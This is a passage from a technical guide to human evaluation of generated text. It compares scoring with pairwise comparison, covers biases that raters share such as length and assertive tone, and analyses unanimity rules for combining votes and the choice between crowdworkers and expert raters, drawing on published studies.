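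Ordinary disagreement between people explains much of this. When a fourth worker compared the same answers, they agreed with the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half a point for pairs that only one side called equal. By the same rule, scores and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time. If the format made no difference, the second figure should be somewhat higher than the first, because both of its verdicts combine three people. So the format probably changed some verdicts, but the study can't show how many because it didn't have a fresh group of workers repeat the same format.

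Another of the study's results suggests caution. Bansal and colleagues collected scores for two answers shown together and turned them into preferences. These disagreed with the preferences from separate scores on 58% of pairs, even though both sets came from scores. Scores and comparisons disagreed at nearly the same rate.

The researchers also had workers explain their judgements of 100 answers. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that named two people once each. Neither answer obeyed it. Workers who scored the answers went through the rules, giving the first answer 4, 4 and 5 and the second 2, 1 and 2. Of the three who compared them, two preferred the second, one because it made more sense and one because the first was boring. When both answers were decent, the scorers mostly explained why each was good, while the comparers looked for a difference.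 In another case, workers scored a denser answer higher but preferred the more accurate one when comparing, so the explanations don't establish a general rule about what each format rewards. An evaluator who cares whether a story follows its prompt should ask about that directly in either format.

### When the format changes the winner

Bansal and colleagues next built two systems from Alpaca. In each, Alpaca generated 64 answers per instruction and an automatic scorer selected which to keep. The researchers trained one scorer on 1-to-7 ratings and the other on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5. Crowdworkers then judged the two systems and plain Alpaca against DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model, on 553 instructions.

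In direct comparisons, plain Alpaca won 33.9% of the time, the system trained on ratings 39.2% and the system trained on comparisons 45.1%. When the higher rating decided each win, the system trained on ratings improved on plain Alpaca by 5.0 points and the system trained on comparisons by 4.3. Each system thus did better than the other when the evaluation format matched its training data.

However, the second lead is only 0.7 points, and the standard error of a single win rate here is about 2 points. The human results therefore show a probable winner in one format and no winner in the other, which is weaker than a reversal. A clearer reversal appeared when GPT-3.5 judged versions built with a different automatic scorer. The system trained on ratings led by 47.7% to 42.0% when judged by scores and trailed by 43.9% to 47.3% in comparisons. GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training data, so each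 system had been trained to satisfy the same judge in one of the two formats, which makes the reversal less surprising.

### Six methods on four models

*Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, by Popp, Keck and colleagues, compared four ways of judging texts and two ways of collecting comments. GPT-4, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Luminous Base each gave 20 answers to a question about a page from a company intranet, and the researchers kept each model's best and worst. Twenty people took part, in four groups of five. One group scored every text from 1 to 5, another said whether each text met each criterion, a third compared all 28 pairs, and the fourth named the best and worst in sets of four. Everyone could write comments and gave an interview afterwards.

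GPT-4 came first overall and Mistral last with every method. Only the middle places changed. Luminous came second in the pairwise comparisons, and Llama came second with the other three methods. With five people per method, chance could easily produce one swap between adjacent models, and Popp and colleagues say their sample is too small for meaningful comparisons of the models.

GPT-4 also ranked first partly because of how the texts were chosen. Both its answers were middling, while the other models' best answers tended to beat them and their worst answers lost badly. Giving equal weight to the best and worst of 20 answers favors consistent models more than a random sample would. Someone who generates several answers and keeps the best might prefer a different model.

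Scoring was by far the cheapest method:

| Method | Average session | Pay per session | Estimated raters needed to compare the models | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 5 | 26 min | €5.29 | 32 | €169 |
| Best-worst scaling | 38 min | €7.65 | 285 | €2,179 |
| Yes or no for each criterion | 33 min | €6.52 | 382 | €2,492 |
| All pairs | 61 min | €12.28 | 299 | €3,673 |

Comparing all pairs takes about 22 times as much rater time as scoring. Longer sessions account for a factor of 2.3, and the rest comes from needing more raters. Popp and colleagues estimated the number of raters from the effects they saw with five people per method, so it could be far off. Using eight texts also puts pairwise comparison at a disadvantage, since each criterion needs 28 choices instead of eight scores. The best-worst figures are too low for a fair comparison, because those raters judged only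 two of the ten criteria.

Popp and colleagues conclude that all four methods gave valid results, because the ranks of the texts correlated strongly with an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. But they had used the same measure to pick each model's worst answer, and choosing answers this way produced part of the correlation.

The interviews are more informative about what can go wrong. Three of the five people who compared pairs found the work tedious or exhausting, and some participants skimmed the repetitive texts. All five who scored texts complained about scrolling up and down the page. Nearly half of the 20 participants had trouble deciding whether a text was "honest", and some couldn't finish without help from the supervisor. Spoken comments were more useful than written ones, which people seldom offered unprompted. An evaluator can find such problems with little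 effort by sitting with a few raters during a pilot.

### Biases that raters share

In the model of a score, $T_i$ stands for a text's quality as raters on average see it. Suppose $T_i = Q_i + B_i$, where $Q_i$ is the quality the evaluator wants to measure and $B_i$ is the effect of something irrelevant that sways all raters alike, such as length or a confident tone. If the two are unrelated, the reliability of one rater is

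$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_B^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance from personal taste and momentary error, leaving strictness aside. The bias appears in the numerator, so it counts as agreement. Let $\sigma_Q^2$ be 0.3 and $\sigma_e^2$ be 0.9. Without bias, reliability is 0.25, and the average of very many raters correlates almost perfectly with the intended quality. A shared bias with a variance of 0.3 raises reliability to 0.40 and lowers that correlation to 0.71.

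A side-by-side display can make both relevant and irrelevant differences easier to notice, and agreement among raters would rise in either case.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed how tone can create a shared bias. They gave 2023 chat models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table excludes refusals.

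| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers had the order backwards, finding the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most. In an earlier round without these instructions, agreement on factual errors had been fairly good (0.64 on Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected coefficient), so agreement alone did not reveal how many errors raters miss. Answers that seemed more assertive also received higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), though they may equally have seemed more assertive because they were good. The workers saw two answers at a time but judged each one separately, and this did not protect them from the bias.

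Length can have a similar effect. In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), GPT-4 wrote answers to 40 general questions with planned flaws, which the researchers checked and edited. Crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs. They ranked answers of about 100 words with several major factual errors (Elo 1025) above correct answers of about 50 words (Elo 970), a gap that implies the wrong answer would win about 58% of the time. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries ranked these the other way round, at 892 and 1029, although they judged only 200 comparisons across all 12 kinds of answer. Asking about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately improved GPT-4's judgements of accuracy but made no significant difference to the crowdworkers'.

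The error rates in both studies come from 2023 models and may not hold for newer ones, but readers' responses to length and a confident tone are less likely to change. Neither study covers fiction, and Wu and Aji excluded creative writing as too subjective. With stories, the equivalent risk is that raters reward length or ornate prose. An evaluator can test for this by including a few pairs in which one story is longer or more polished but has an obvious plot hole.

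### Are comparisons easier to distract?

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) compared how well the two formats resist stylistic distractions, using four open-weight language models as judges instead of people. After the models had judged pairs of chatbot answers, the researchers had another model rewrite the losing answers to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and told it to keep their content. The verdict then flipped in about 35% of pairwise comparisons and 9% of cases judged by absolute scores.

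Part of this gap may arise because scores tie more often than comparisons do. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the models gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time but called them equal in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. A model that rarely separates two texts will rarely reverse its judgment of them. But scores were also more robust in a harder test, where two of the models had to choose between an answer that followed its formatting instructions and one that broke some of them. Making the faulty answer more assertive sharply reduced accuracy in comparisons but hardly affected it in scoring. Tripathi and colleagues recommend absolute scores for judging correctness and instruction-following, and warn that comparisons exaggerate small differences.

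Human raters might react differently. An evaluator could run the same test on them by rewriting the losing stories in a grander style, keeping the plots, and having new raters judge the original and rewritten versions in both formats. The original pairs are needed as a baseline because some verdicts will change whenever new people judge them.

### Scoring two texts on one screen

In the simplest combined design, raters see two texts for the same prompt and score each one. This gives researchers a rating for each system as well as a direct comparison between them.

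Karpinska and colleagues tried this with 200 prompts, each with a human-written story and one by GPT-2. Three crowdworkers per prompt scored both stories:

| | Human-written story | GPT-2 story |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| Coherence | 3.83 | 3.39 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Likability | 3.48 | 2.99 |

Other workers who saw GPT-2's stories on their own had scored them close to human stories. The change came mostly from lower scores for GPT-2, whose relevance fell from 3.44 to 2.70. Workers still scored the two kinds of story equally on grammar, and GPT-2's sentences were usually grammatical, so they were not marking the weaker story down on everything. The English teachers in the study, who had scored the two kinds of story a week apart, also said that seeing them together would have helped them keep a steady scale. The joint task cost slightly less, at 17.5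 cents per story instead of 20.

Agreement among workers stayed low, with Krippendorff's alpha at most 0.20 for any criterion and slightly below zero for the likability of GPT-2's stories. The gap in relevance is still more than ten times its standard error if the 600 scores per source are treated as independent. Treating them that way overstates the certainty, because a few workers did much of the scoring, but the gap is too large for this to account for it.

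The drawback is that a story's score depends on the story shown beside it, as with the translations that Zouhar and colleagues showed together. If system A always appears beside a human-written story and system B beside a weak model's, B will look better than it should. The evaluator should either show the same human story beside both systems' texts or choose the accompanying stories at random. Scores collected this way also can't be compared with scores from studies that show one text at a time.

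### Scores relative to a reference text

*RankME* builds on *magnitude estimation*, in which a rater sees a reference text with a fixed score, say 100, and gives 200 to a text that seems twice as good and 50 to one that seems half as good. The scale has no upper limit, so good texts can't pile up at the top. RankME also shows the rater all systems' outputs for the same input together, and the rater scores each one relative to the reference. The scores give both the order of the outputs and how far apart they seem.

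The test used three systems that turn structured data into short descriptions. Three crowdworkers judged each of 100 outputs per system with a 6-point scale, plain magnitude estimation or RankME. They judged the three criteria either in one task or in separate tasks. The figures are intraclass correlations:

| Criterion | Tasks | 6-point scale | Plain magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
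| Overall quality | One | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Overall quality | Separate | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Naturalness | One | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Naturalness | Separate | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Informativeness | One | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Informativeness | Separate | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

RankME had the highest reliability whenever workers judged one criterion at a time. Plain magnitude estimation accounted for much of its lead over the 6-point scale on quality. Showing the outputs together added 0.08 to reliability for quality and 0.15 for naturalness.

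Separating the criteria mattered more than any of this for overall quality, where even the 6-point scale rose from 0.02 to 0.41. It also kept the criteria distinct, as the correlation between naturalness and quality on the 6-point scale fell from 0.54 to about zero. However, workers who judged naturalness in a separate task also no longer saw the input data.

The researchers also reduced the RankME numbers to wins, losses and ties and estimated the systems' strengths with TrueSkill, an algorithm that updates its estimates after each comparison. On every criterion, this put the three systems in the same order as the RankME numbers had, so ranking these systems did not require the sizes of the differences.

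The method may not transfer easily to long fiction, because few people could say what makes one story twice as good as another. Hosking and colleagues based their procedure on RankME but showed only two answers at a time and used a 1-to-5 scale, because they expected five full answers at once to overload raters.

### Order from comparisons, level from ratings

Zhao and colleagues merged their experts' ratings and comparisons of paintings into one set of scores. Their procedure uses the comparisons for the order and a few well-agreed ratings to fix the scale:

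1. For each quality, the researchers choose up to two *anchors* at each of the levels 2, 3 and 4. They pick the paintings on whose scores the experts differ least, and skip levels 1 and 5 to avoid distortions at the ends of the scale.
2. They compute Elo ratings from the comparisons. After each pass through the data, they move every anchor 15% of the way back towards the Elo rating set for its level. Neighbouring levels are 400 points apart.
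3. They convert each painting's Elo rating $q_i$ to the 1-to-5 scale with an S-shaped curve:

$$\hat{s}_i = 1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-(aq_i + b)}}$$

The researchers choose $a$ and $b$ so that the anchors' converted ratings come close to their average scores. If the anchors for levels 2, 3 and 4 have 1,100, 1,500 and 1,900 points, a painting with 1,700 points scores about 3.5. The curve keeps every score between 1 and 5.

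As a check, Zhao and colleagues replaced Elo with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. With anchors, the two sets of scores differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without them. This shows that the choice of model hardly affects the result, but both models use the same judgements and anchors, so their agreement doesn't show that the scores are right.

The anchors are the weak point. All five experts gave the same score in only 5.7% of cases, or about three of a panel's 50 paintings for each quality, so they only approximately agreed on some anchors. Choosing anchors for agreement also does not remove a bias that the experts share.

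For stories, a cheaper version would be to compare most texts and have several raters score only a small reference set. Once those scores are fixed, the evaluator can place new stories by comparing them with the reference stories, which would keep results comparable from month to month without relying on raters to remember a scale. Zhao and colleagues do something similar with unlabelled paintings, but they use a model to compare each painting with 10 drawn from a fixed pool of 50.

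### Which purpose calls for which format

Ratings and rankings can produce different winners, so an evaluator who uses both should decide beforehand which one settles the main question. Otherwise, they may be tempted to report whichever result favours the system they prefer.

| Purpose | Format | What to take care of |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which of two similar systems readers prefer | Pairwise comparison | Ask separately whether each text is usable, so that rare disasters show up |
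| Decide whether a system is good enough to use | Scores for single texts | Describe each point on the scale and include human-written texts |
| Find a system's weaknesses | Scores on separate criteria | Collect each criterion in its own task |
| Check facts or obedience to instructions | Yes-or-no questions about each text | Give raters the time and means to check, and test them on planted errors |
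| Rank several systems that write short texts | Scores with several texts on one screen | Vary at random which systems appear together |
| Follow systems over months | Comparisons with fixed reference texts | Keep the same references and the levels assigned to them |

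## Counting only unanimous votes

When several raters compare the same two stories, the evaluator usually takes the majority vote as the result. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), for example, used the majority vote of three raters for each pair of screen designs and reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.525. A stricter evaluator can apply a *unanimity rule*, which counts a pair only if all its raters chose the same text.

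The unanimity rule is appealing because one careless rater can't decide which text wins. If one of three raters clicks at random, that rater picks the winner under majority voting whenever the other two disagree. Requiring unanimity prevents this, but the random clicks then remove about half of the pairs on which the other two agree.

### What three or five votes can tell

Suppose one story in each pair really is better, and each of three raters independently picks it 70% of the time. All three pick the better story in 34.3% of pairs (0.7³) and the worse one in 2.7% (0.3³), so they are unanimous on 37% of pairs and right on 93% of those. A majority vote decides every pair and is right on 78%.

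| Raters | Rule | Pairs that count | Counted pairs with the right winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Majority | 100% | 78% |
| 3 | Unanimous | 37% | 93% |
| 5 | Majority | 100% | 84% |
| 5 | At least four agree | 56% | 94% |
| 5 | Unanimous | 17% | 99% |

The winner's lead in votes determines how far to trust the result. If each rater is right with probability $p$ and the winner leads by $m$ votes, then

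$$\text{odds that the winner is right} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^m$$

With $p$ at 0.7, a 2–1 vote has 7 to 3 odds of being right, the same as one rater's vote. A 4–1 vote is as reliable as a 3–0 vote, at 93%, because both have a three-vote lead, but an evaluator who requires five raters to be unanimous discards it. Requiring at least four of the five raters to agree keeps more than three times as many pairs, with a small loss of accuracy.

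### Unanimity by chance

Raters who guess are sometimes unanimous too. If $m$ raters each choose at random among $k$ equally likely answers, they all agree with probability $1/k^{m-1}$:

| What each rater gives | Possible answers | Three raters | Five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better of two texts | 2 | 25% | 6.3% |
| The better of two texts, or a tie | 3 | 11% | 1.2% |
| A score from 1 to 5 | 5 | 4% | 0.16% |
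| A full order of three texts | 6 | 2.8% (1 in 36) | 0.08% |

These baselines matter when an evaluator compares formats. In the painting study by Zhao and colleagues, all five experts gave the same answer in 42.4% of comparisons but the same score to only 5.7% of paintings. Unanimity was about seven times as common in comparisons, which may be partly because the experts had three answers to choose from when comparing and five when scoring. They can also agree on which painting is better without agreeing on either painting's score.

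Zhao and colleagues therefore call the two percentages descriptive only. When they converted the scores into wins, losses and ties on the same pairs, the experts were unanimous on 28.7% of pairs, compared with 42.4% for direct preferences. At least four of the five experts agreed on 52.7% of pairs with converted scores and 65.6% with direct preferences. Direct comparison still produced more agreement on this measure, but the advantage was much smaller than sevenfold.

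The 1.2% baseline for unanimous votes is right only if raters use each possible answer equally often. Individual experts in this study chose the first painting in 53% to 70% of their comparisons. Five people answering at random, with a 60% chance of choosing the first painting, 30% the second and 10% a tie, would be unanimous on 8% of pairs.

### How often real raters are unanimous

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of figures. Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree compared research reports written by AI systems. Three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs and had to choose one report. All three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, any two of the three agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428.

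If three raters choose each side equally often, they are unanimous on a fraction $(1 + 3\kappa)/4$ of pairs. Kappa ranged from 0.503 for law questions to 0.348 for arts questions, which implies that the experts were unanimous on about 63% of the law pairs and 51% of the arts pairs. Keeping only unanimous pairs would therefore increase the proportion of law pairs relative to arts pairs.

The researchers kept only the two best reports for each question, which made the choice harder and lowered these rates. But the experts had to pass a practice round, and their instructions told them to put answering the question ahead of usefulness, completeness and coherence when these criteria conflicted. Readers without such instructions would probably agree less.

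A unanimity rate of 58% could arise in different ways. Perhaps all the pairs were equally hard and each of the three experts picked the better report 83% of the time, so 99% of the unanimous verdicts are right. Or perhaps 44% of the pairs were obvious to everyone and the experts guessed on the rest. They would then have agreed by chance on a quarter of the guessed pairs, and about a quarter of all unanimous verdicts would be meaningless. The truth probably lies between these cases. An evaluator can find out by asking a fourth rater about the pairs that split 2–1. The fourth rater would side with the majority about 72% of the time if the pairs were equally hard, and 50% if the experts were guessing.

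The same uncertainty affects Lv and colleagues' claim that the 71.4% agreement between experts is a practical upper limit for any model trained to predict the experts' preferences. But the model has to predict the majority of three votes, not one expert's vote. If all pairs were equally hard, a model that always picked the better report would match the majority 92% of the time. The limit would be near 72% only if all the disagreements came from pairs where each expert's vote was random.

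Agreement is higher when one text is clearly better. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had five well-known cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts choose the funnier of two captions from the New Yorker's cartoon contest. Two randomly chosen experts agreed 77% of the time when readers' votes had ranked the captions 1st and 1,000th, and 68% when the ranks were 30th and 300th. All five experts will have been unanimous less often than this.

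On the closer pairs, the experts agreed with one another more often (68%) than they agreed with the readers' ranking (62%). If each expert had disagreed with that ranking independently, two experts would have agreed only 53% of the time. They evidently share some tastes or reading habits that the public doesn't, so their unanimous verdicts partly reflect what professionals find funny. This overlap also limits how much a majority vote can improve on a single expert. On the easier pairs, the majority of the five experts matched the readers' ranking 84% of the time, compared with 78% for the average expert. Independent votes would have matched it 93% of the time, though with only 50 pairs the 84% estimate is uncertain by about five points.

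Raters are unanimous more often when a question has a checkable answer. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared pairs of reasoning paths and judged either one better, both equally good, or both equally bad. All three agreed on 70 of 100 items, compared with about 6% expected from random guessing.

Agreement coefficients are a poor substitute when a study doesn't publish its rate of unanimity. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.416 for three students who judged 90 pairs of jokes, with ties allowed. Each vote was coded with a "winner-model label". If this means the first or second joke, and ties were rare, any two students agreed about 71% of the time. But if it means the name of one of the nine models, students who tossed coins could have reached an alpha of about 0.44, because chance agreement would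 be calculated as if they could name any of the nine, when each pair offered only two.

### How the rule distorts the result

Suppose each vote has a 60% chance of going to system A. Three raters all choose A on 21.6% of pairs and all choose B on 6.4%, so A wins 77% of the unanimous pairs. Counting only those pairs triples A's lead on the Elo scale, from 70 points to 211.

The same thing happens when readers differ in taste. Suppose two thirds of readers always prefer A's style, one third always prefer B's, and the evaluator draws three new raters for each pair. On average, all three raters prefer A on 8 of every 27 pairs and B on 1 of every 27. A therefore wins 89% of the unanimous pairs and B only 11%, although a third of readers prefer B.

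| A's win rate, by counting rule | Each vote has a 60% chance of going to A | Two thirds of readers always prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all votes | 60% | 67% |
| Majority of three | 65% | 74% |
| Unanimous votes of three | 77% | 89% |
| Unanimous votes of five | 88% | 97% |

Majority voting also exaggerates the lead, but much less. Under both rules the exaggeration grows with the number of raters, so win rates from studies with three raters per pair are not comparable to those from studies with five. The larger lead among unanimous pairs isn't stronger evidence, since in the first example it comes from only 28 of every 100 pairs.

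If a fixed panel of three people from the divided readership judges every pair, there is a one-in-three chance that they share a taste and are unanimous every time. Otherwise they are never unanimous, and the evaluator has no data.

The rule can also change the winner. Suppose everyone prefers A's story on 25 of 100 prompts, and on the other 75 each rater has a 70% chance of preferring B's. B receives 52.5% of the votes. But five raters will be unanimous on all of the first 25 prompts and on only about 13 of the others, so A wins 67% of the unanimous pairs. Counting only unanimous votes gives clear wins more weight than narrow ones. An evaluator may have good reason to do this, but should state the choice explicitly.

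Counting only unanimous votes does not remove biases that raters share. If the story most raters prefer in the 70% example is actually the worse one, and they prefer it only because it is longer or more ornate, they would be unanimous just as often, but 93% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

Selecting texts by agreement on their scores has similar effects. In *StoryER*, Chen, Vo and colleagues (2022) had eight crowdworkers score each of 400 stories from 1 to 5. They kept the 200 with the lowest variance, half of them popular with online readers and half unpopular. This removes stories that some people love and others hate. They then tested an automatic scorer on the remaining stories, and its scores correlated with the human averages at 0.58. The correlation would probably have been lower on all 400.

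Agreement can also depend on the quality of the answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two trained raters with a detailed rubric gave the same score on a 1-to-5 scale in 52.2% of cases and differed by more than two points in 17.1%. They tended to agree on which answers were poor but disagree on which were very good. Keeping only matching scores would therefore leave a sample with too many poor answers and too few very good ones.

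### Pairs with more than one defensible answer

The calculations so far are mostly based on the assumption that one story is better and that raters who choose the other are mistaken. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when this assumption fails. They call a rating task *indeterminate* when many of its items have several correct answers, either because the question is ambiguous or people have principled reasons to disagree.

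They trace a vote back through three stages. A rater has a set of answers that they would accept after careful thought. Lapses of attention may change that set, and the rater then has to pick one answer from it. In their notation,

$$O = F(E\,\theta^*)$$

where $\theta^*$ gives the share of raters who hold each set of acceptable answers, $E$ describes the lapses, $F$ describes how people choose when they would accept more than one answer, and $O$ gives the shares of votes that the evaluator sees. The unanimity rule targets the lapses but may amplify the effects of $F$.

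Suppose 80% of readers think either of two stories, A or B, could reasonably win, and 20% accept only A. If the undecided readers choose at random, A gets 60% of the votes and three raters are unanimous 28% of the time. If 90% of the undecided readers instead choose A because it is longer, A gets 92% of the votes and three raters are unanimous 78% of the time. The votes then suggest a near-consensus, even though 80% of readers would have accepted B as the winner.

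Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. In a test on toxic comments, they compared ways of choosing which of five commercial language models should replace human raters. The usual method selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several correct answers. The experiment didn't involve stories or a unanimity rule, but a rater who must pick one text also can't show that they found the other reasonable. A tie button recovers some of this information if the instructions explain that a tie can mean "either could win" as well as "equally good".

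*Hidden Consensus* (2026) shows how common such cases can be. Of 107 prompts, 79.4% had more than one response that at least two of three raters accepted, and only 19.6% had exactly one. Counting only the top response for each prompt ranked three sources A, B, C, while counting every response that a majority accepted ranked them B, A, C. A system whose answers are often acceptable but seldom the favourite does badly when only favourites count, and would probably do even worse if the favourites had to be unanimous.

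*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined the causes of 100 disagreements from each of two collections of human preferences. Raters disagreed about how long an answer should be, how to organise it, whether and how a model should refuse a request, and matters of personal taste. Discarding split votes removes careless ratings, but it also removes these differences, which someone choosing a system for a varied audience may need to know about.

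### Other ways to combine votes

The simplest alternative is to report each system's share of all votes and the number of pairs that split 3–0 and 2–1. This uses every judgement, doesn't exaggerate the lead, and lets readers apply whichever rule they prefer. An evaluator who also reports a unanimous win rate should state how many pairs it covers. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) does this for repeated answers by language models, reporting accuracy on unanimous items alongside the share of items that were unanimous, because higher accuracy may mean answering fewer questions.

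Majority voting is more useful when each pair needs a single label, for example to train a model. It always gives a winner if an odd number of raters must choose between two texts. With a tie option, three raters can give three different answers, which happens 22% of the time if they guess at random. Lv and colleagues barred ties because, in their pilots, ties were concentrated on borderline pairs and produced the noisiest part of the data. They also planned to add a fourth expert where needed and discard pairs that still had no majority. With three forced choices, that could happen only if a fourth vote made the result 2–2.

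A survey of language models, *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023), used two raters for some of its pairs and counted opposite choices as a tie. This distorts the win rate less than discarding them. If each vote has a 60% chance of going to A, both raters choose A on 36% of pairs and they disagree on 48%. Counting each disagreement as half a win gives A a win rate of 60%, the same as its share of the votes, while dropping the disagreements gives 69%. The survey also counted a pair as a win when one rater had a preference and the other chose a tie, which makes close pairs look more decisive than they were.

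An evaluator can give more weight to reliable raters. If a rater's chance $p$ of being right were known, the best weight for their vote would be $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so one 90% rater should outvote two 70% raters. Because nobody knows the right answers for stories, models such as Dawid–Skene estimate reliability from how well each rater agrees with the rest. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites annotation studies in which, with 10 to 20 fairly good raters, a simple majority vote did better than such models because the models fitted noise. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that weighted voting did substantially better than majority voting, but its voters were language models.

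On matters of taste, weighting raters by agreement has a similar flaw to the unanimity rule. The third of readers who always prefer B's style would disagree with most other raters, so a model based on one right answer per pair would treat them as unreliable. Another paper with the same main title, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), groups raters who tend to agree and models each group's judgements separately. It then combines the groups by majority vote, but an evaluator could skip that step and report a win rate for each group. Grouping raters this way requires that they have judged many of the same pairs.

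Raters can also discuss their disagreements, as the English teachers who scored the GPT-2 stories did. Discussion can correct a misreading, but the votes are then no longer independent, so the 93% in the opening example no longer applies. The evaluator should record everyone's vote before the discussion and report those votes too.

No published experiment seems to have tested the unanimity rule against these alternatives on generated text. Zhou and colleagues collected five votes per pair and a separate ranking by readers, which is much of what a test needs, but they reported accuracy only for individual experts and the majority. A fuller test could have 30 people judge every pair. The researcher would repeatedly draw three of them, apply each rule to their votes, and check how closely the resulting win rate matched the vote share among the other 27. The comparison would have to include the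 pairs that the unanimity rule discards, because measuring accuracy only on the easy pairs would favour that rule.

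## Choosing between crowdworkers and expert raters

The result of an evaluation depends on who the raters are, regardless of how the evaluator counts their votes. Crowdworkers are quick to hire in large numbers. *Expert raters*, people trained to judge writing, such as language teachers, editors and professional writers, are harder to find and usually cost more. They are worth hiring if they judge more consistently than crowdworkers or notice differences that crowdworkers miss. But experts and the public may prefer different stories, in which case hiring experts changes what the evaluation measures.

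### Telling human stories from GPT-2's

Karpinska and colleagues gave crowdworkers and experts the same 400 stories, all cut to at most 150 words. Reddit users had written 200 of them for 200 prompts, and GPT-2 wrote the other 200 for the same prompts. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The researchers did not tell them that a program had written half of the stories. The experts were three English teachers, who scored the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later. In the runs below, each crowdworker saw either human stories or GPT-2 stories, but not both. The researchers ran the human-story task on three days, with new workers each time.

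| Raters and stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |
| Crowdworkers, human stories, day 1 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Crowdworkers, human stories, day 2 | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Crowdworkers, human stories, day 3 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
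| Crowdworkers, GPT-2 stories | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |

The teachers rated the human stories much higher than GPT-2's on everything except grammar, which GPT-2 handled well. The crowdworkers' results varied by day. The first day's workers rated the human stories significantly higher on coherence and relevance, the second day's on relevance and likability, and the third day's on coherence alone.

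One sentence in the paper compares the teachers' scores for GPT-2's stories with the crowdworkers' scores for human stories, which makes the teachers look harsher than they were. The two groups gave GPT-2's stories similar coherence scores (3.73 and 3.82). The teachers distinguished human stories from GPT-2's on coherence mostly by scoring the human stories higher than the crowdworkers did. On relevance, they did so by scoring GPT-2's stories lower, at 2.54 compared with the crowdworkers' 3.44.

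Much of the crowdworkers' apparent failure to tell human stories from model-generated ones came from the study design, which favoured the teachers. The same three teachers scored both kinds of story, so their strictness cancelled out, whereas different crowdworkers scored each kind. In the side-by-side task described earlier, crowdworkers also rated the human stories higher, by about two thirds of the teachers' margin on coherence, relevance and likability.

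Agreement, as measured by alpha, would have been a poor guide to which group to hire. On the human-written stories, the teachers' alpha was 0.19 for grammar, 0.14 for coherence and 0.25 for relevance, while the first day's crowdworkers reached 0.21, 0.14 and 0.27. Yet all three teachers gave the same grammar score to 35.5% of these stories, compared with 15.5% for the three crowdworkers. The teachers' scores were clustered near the top of the scale, which lowers alpha. The teachers had the higher alpha where the stories varied most, which was on the relevance of GPT-2's stories (0.54 against 0.10).

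A second panel of three certified teachers, hired through the freelancing website Upwork, also scored human stories significantly higher on coherence (4.55 versus 3.99), relevance and likability, with no difference in grammar. So the result doesn't depend on the first three teachers, who came from the researchers' own circle.

This result depends on the use of GPT-2. Its stories often strayed from the prompt within a few sentences, and an attentive reader will notice that. Telling apart two current models that both stay on topic is a different task, and this experiment can't show whether crowdworkers or expert raters are better at it.

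### The same task on different days

The crowdworkers' relevance scores fell on the third day by about as much as the gap between human and GPT-2 stories on the first, although each run used the same task and started at the same time of day. Likability scores rose by 0.36 points on the second day and fell back on the third. Alpha for grammar was 0.21 on the first day, −0.03 on the second and 0.18 on the third.

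Part of the cause is how crowdsourced work is distributed. Most workers scored one or two stories, while a very few scored more than half. If one worker supplies half the scores and is half a point stricter than the rest, the average drops by a quarter of a point. The 600 scores in each run therefore gave far less information than 600 independent scores would have.

The other cause is that many workers didn't read the stories. Karpinska and colleagues found that workers whose median time per story was under 40 seconds gave about 42% of the ratings on average across their experiments, with a range of 20% to 72%. Removing these workers from the second day's data raised the average coherence rating from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38, but left the average for relevance almost unchanged.

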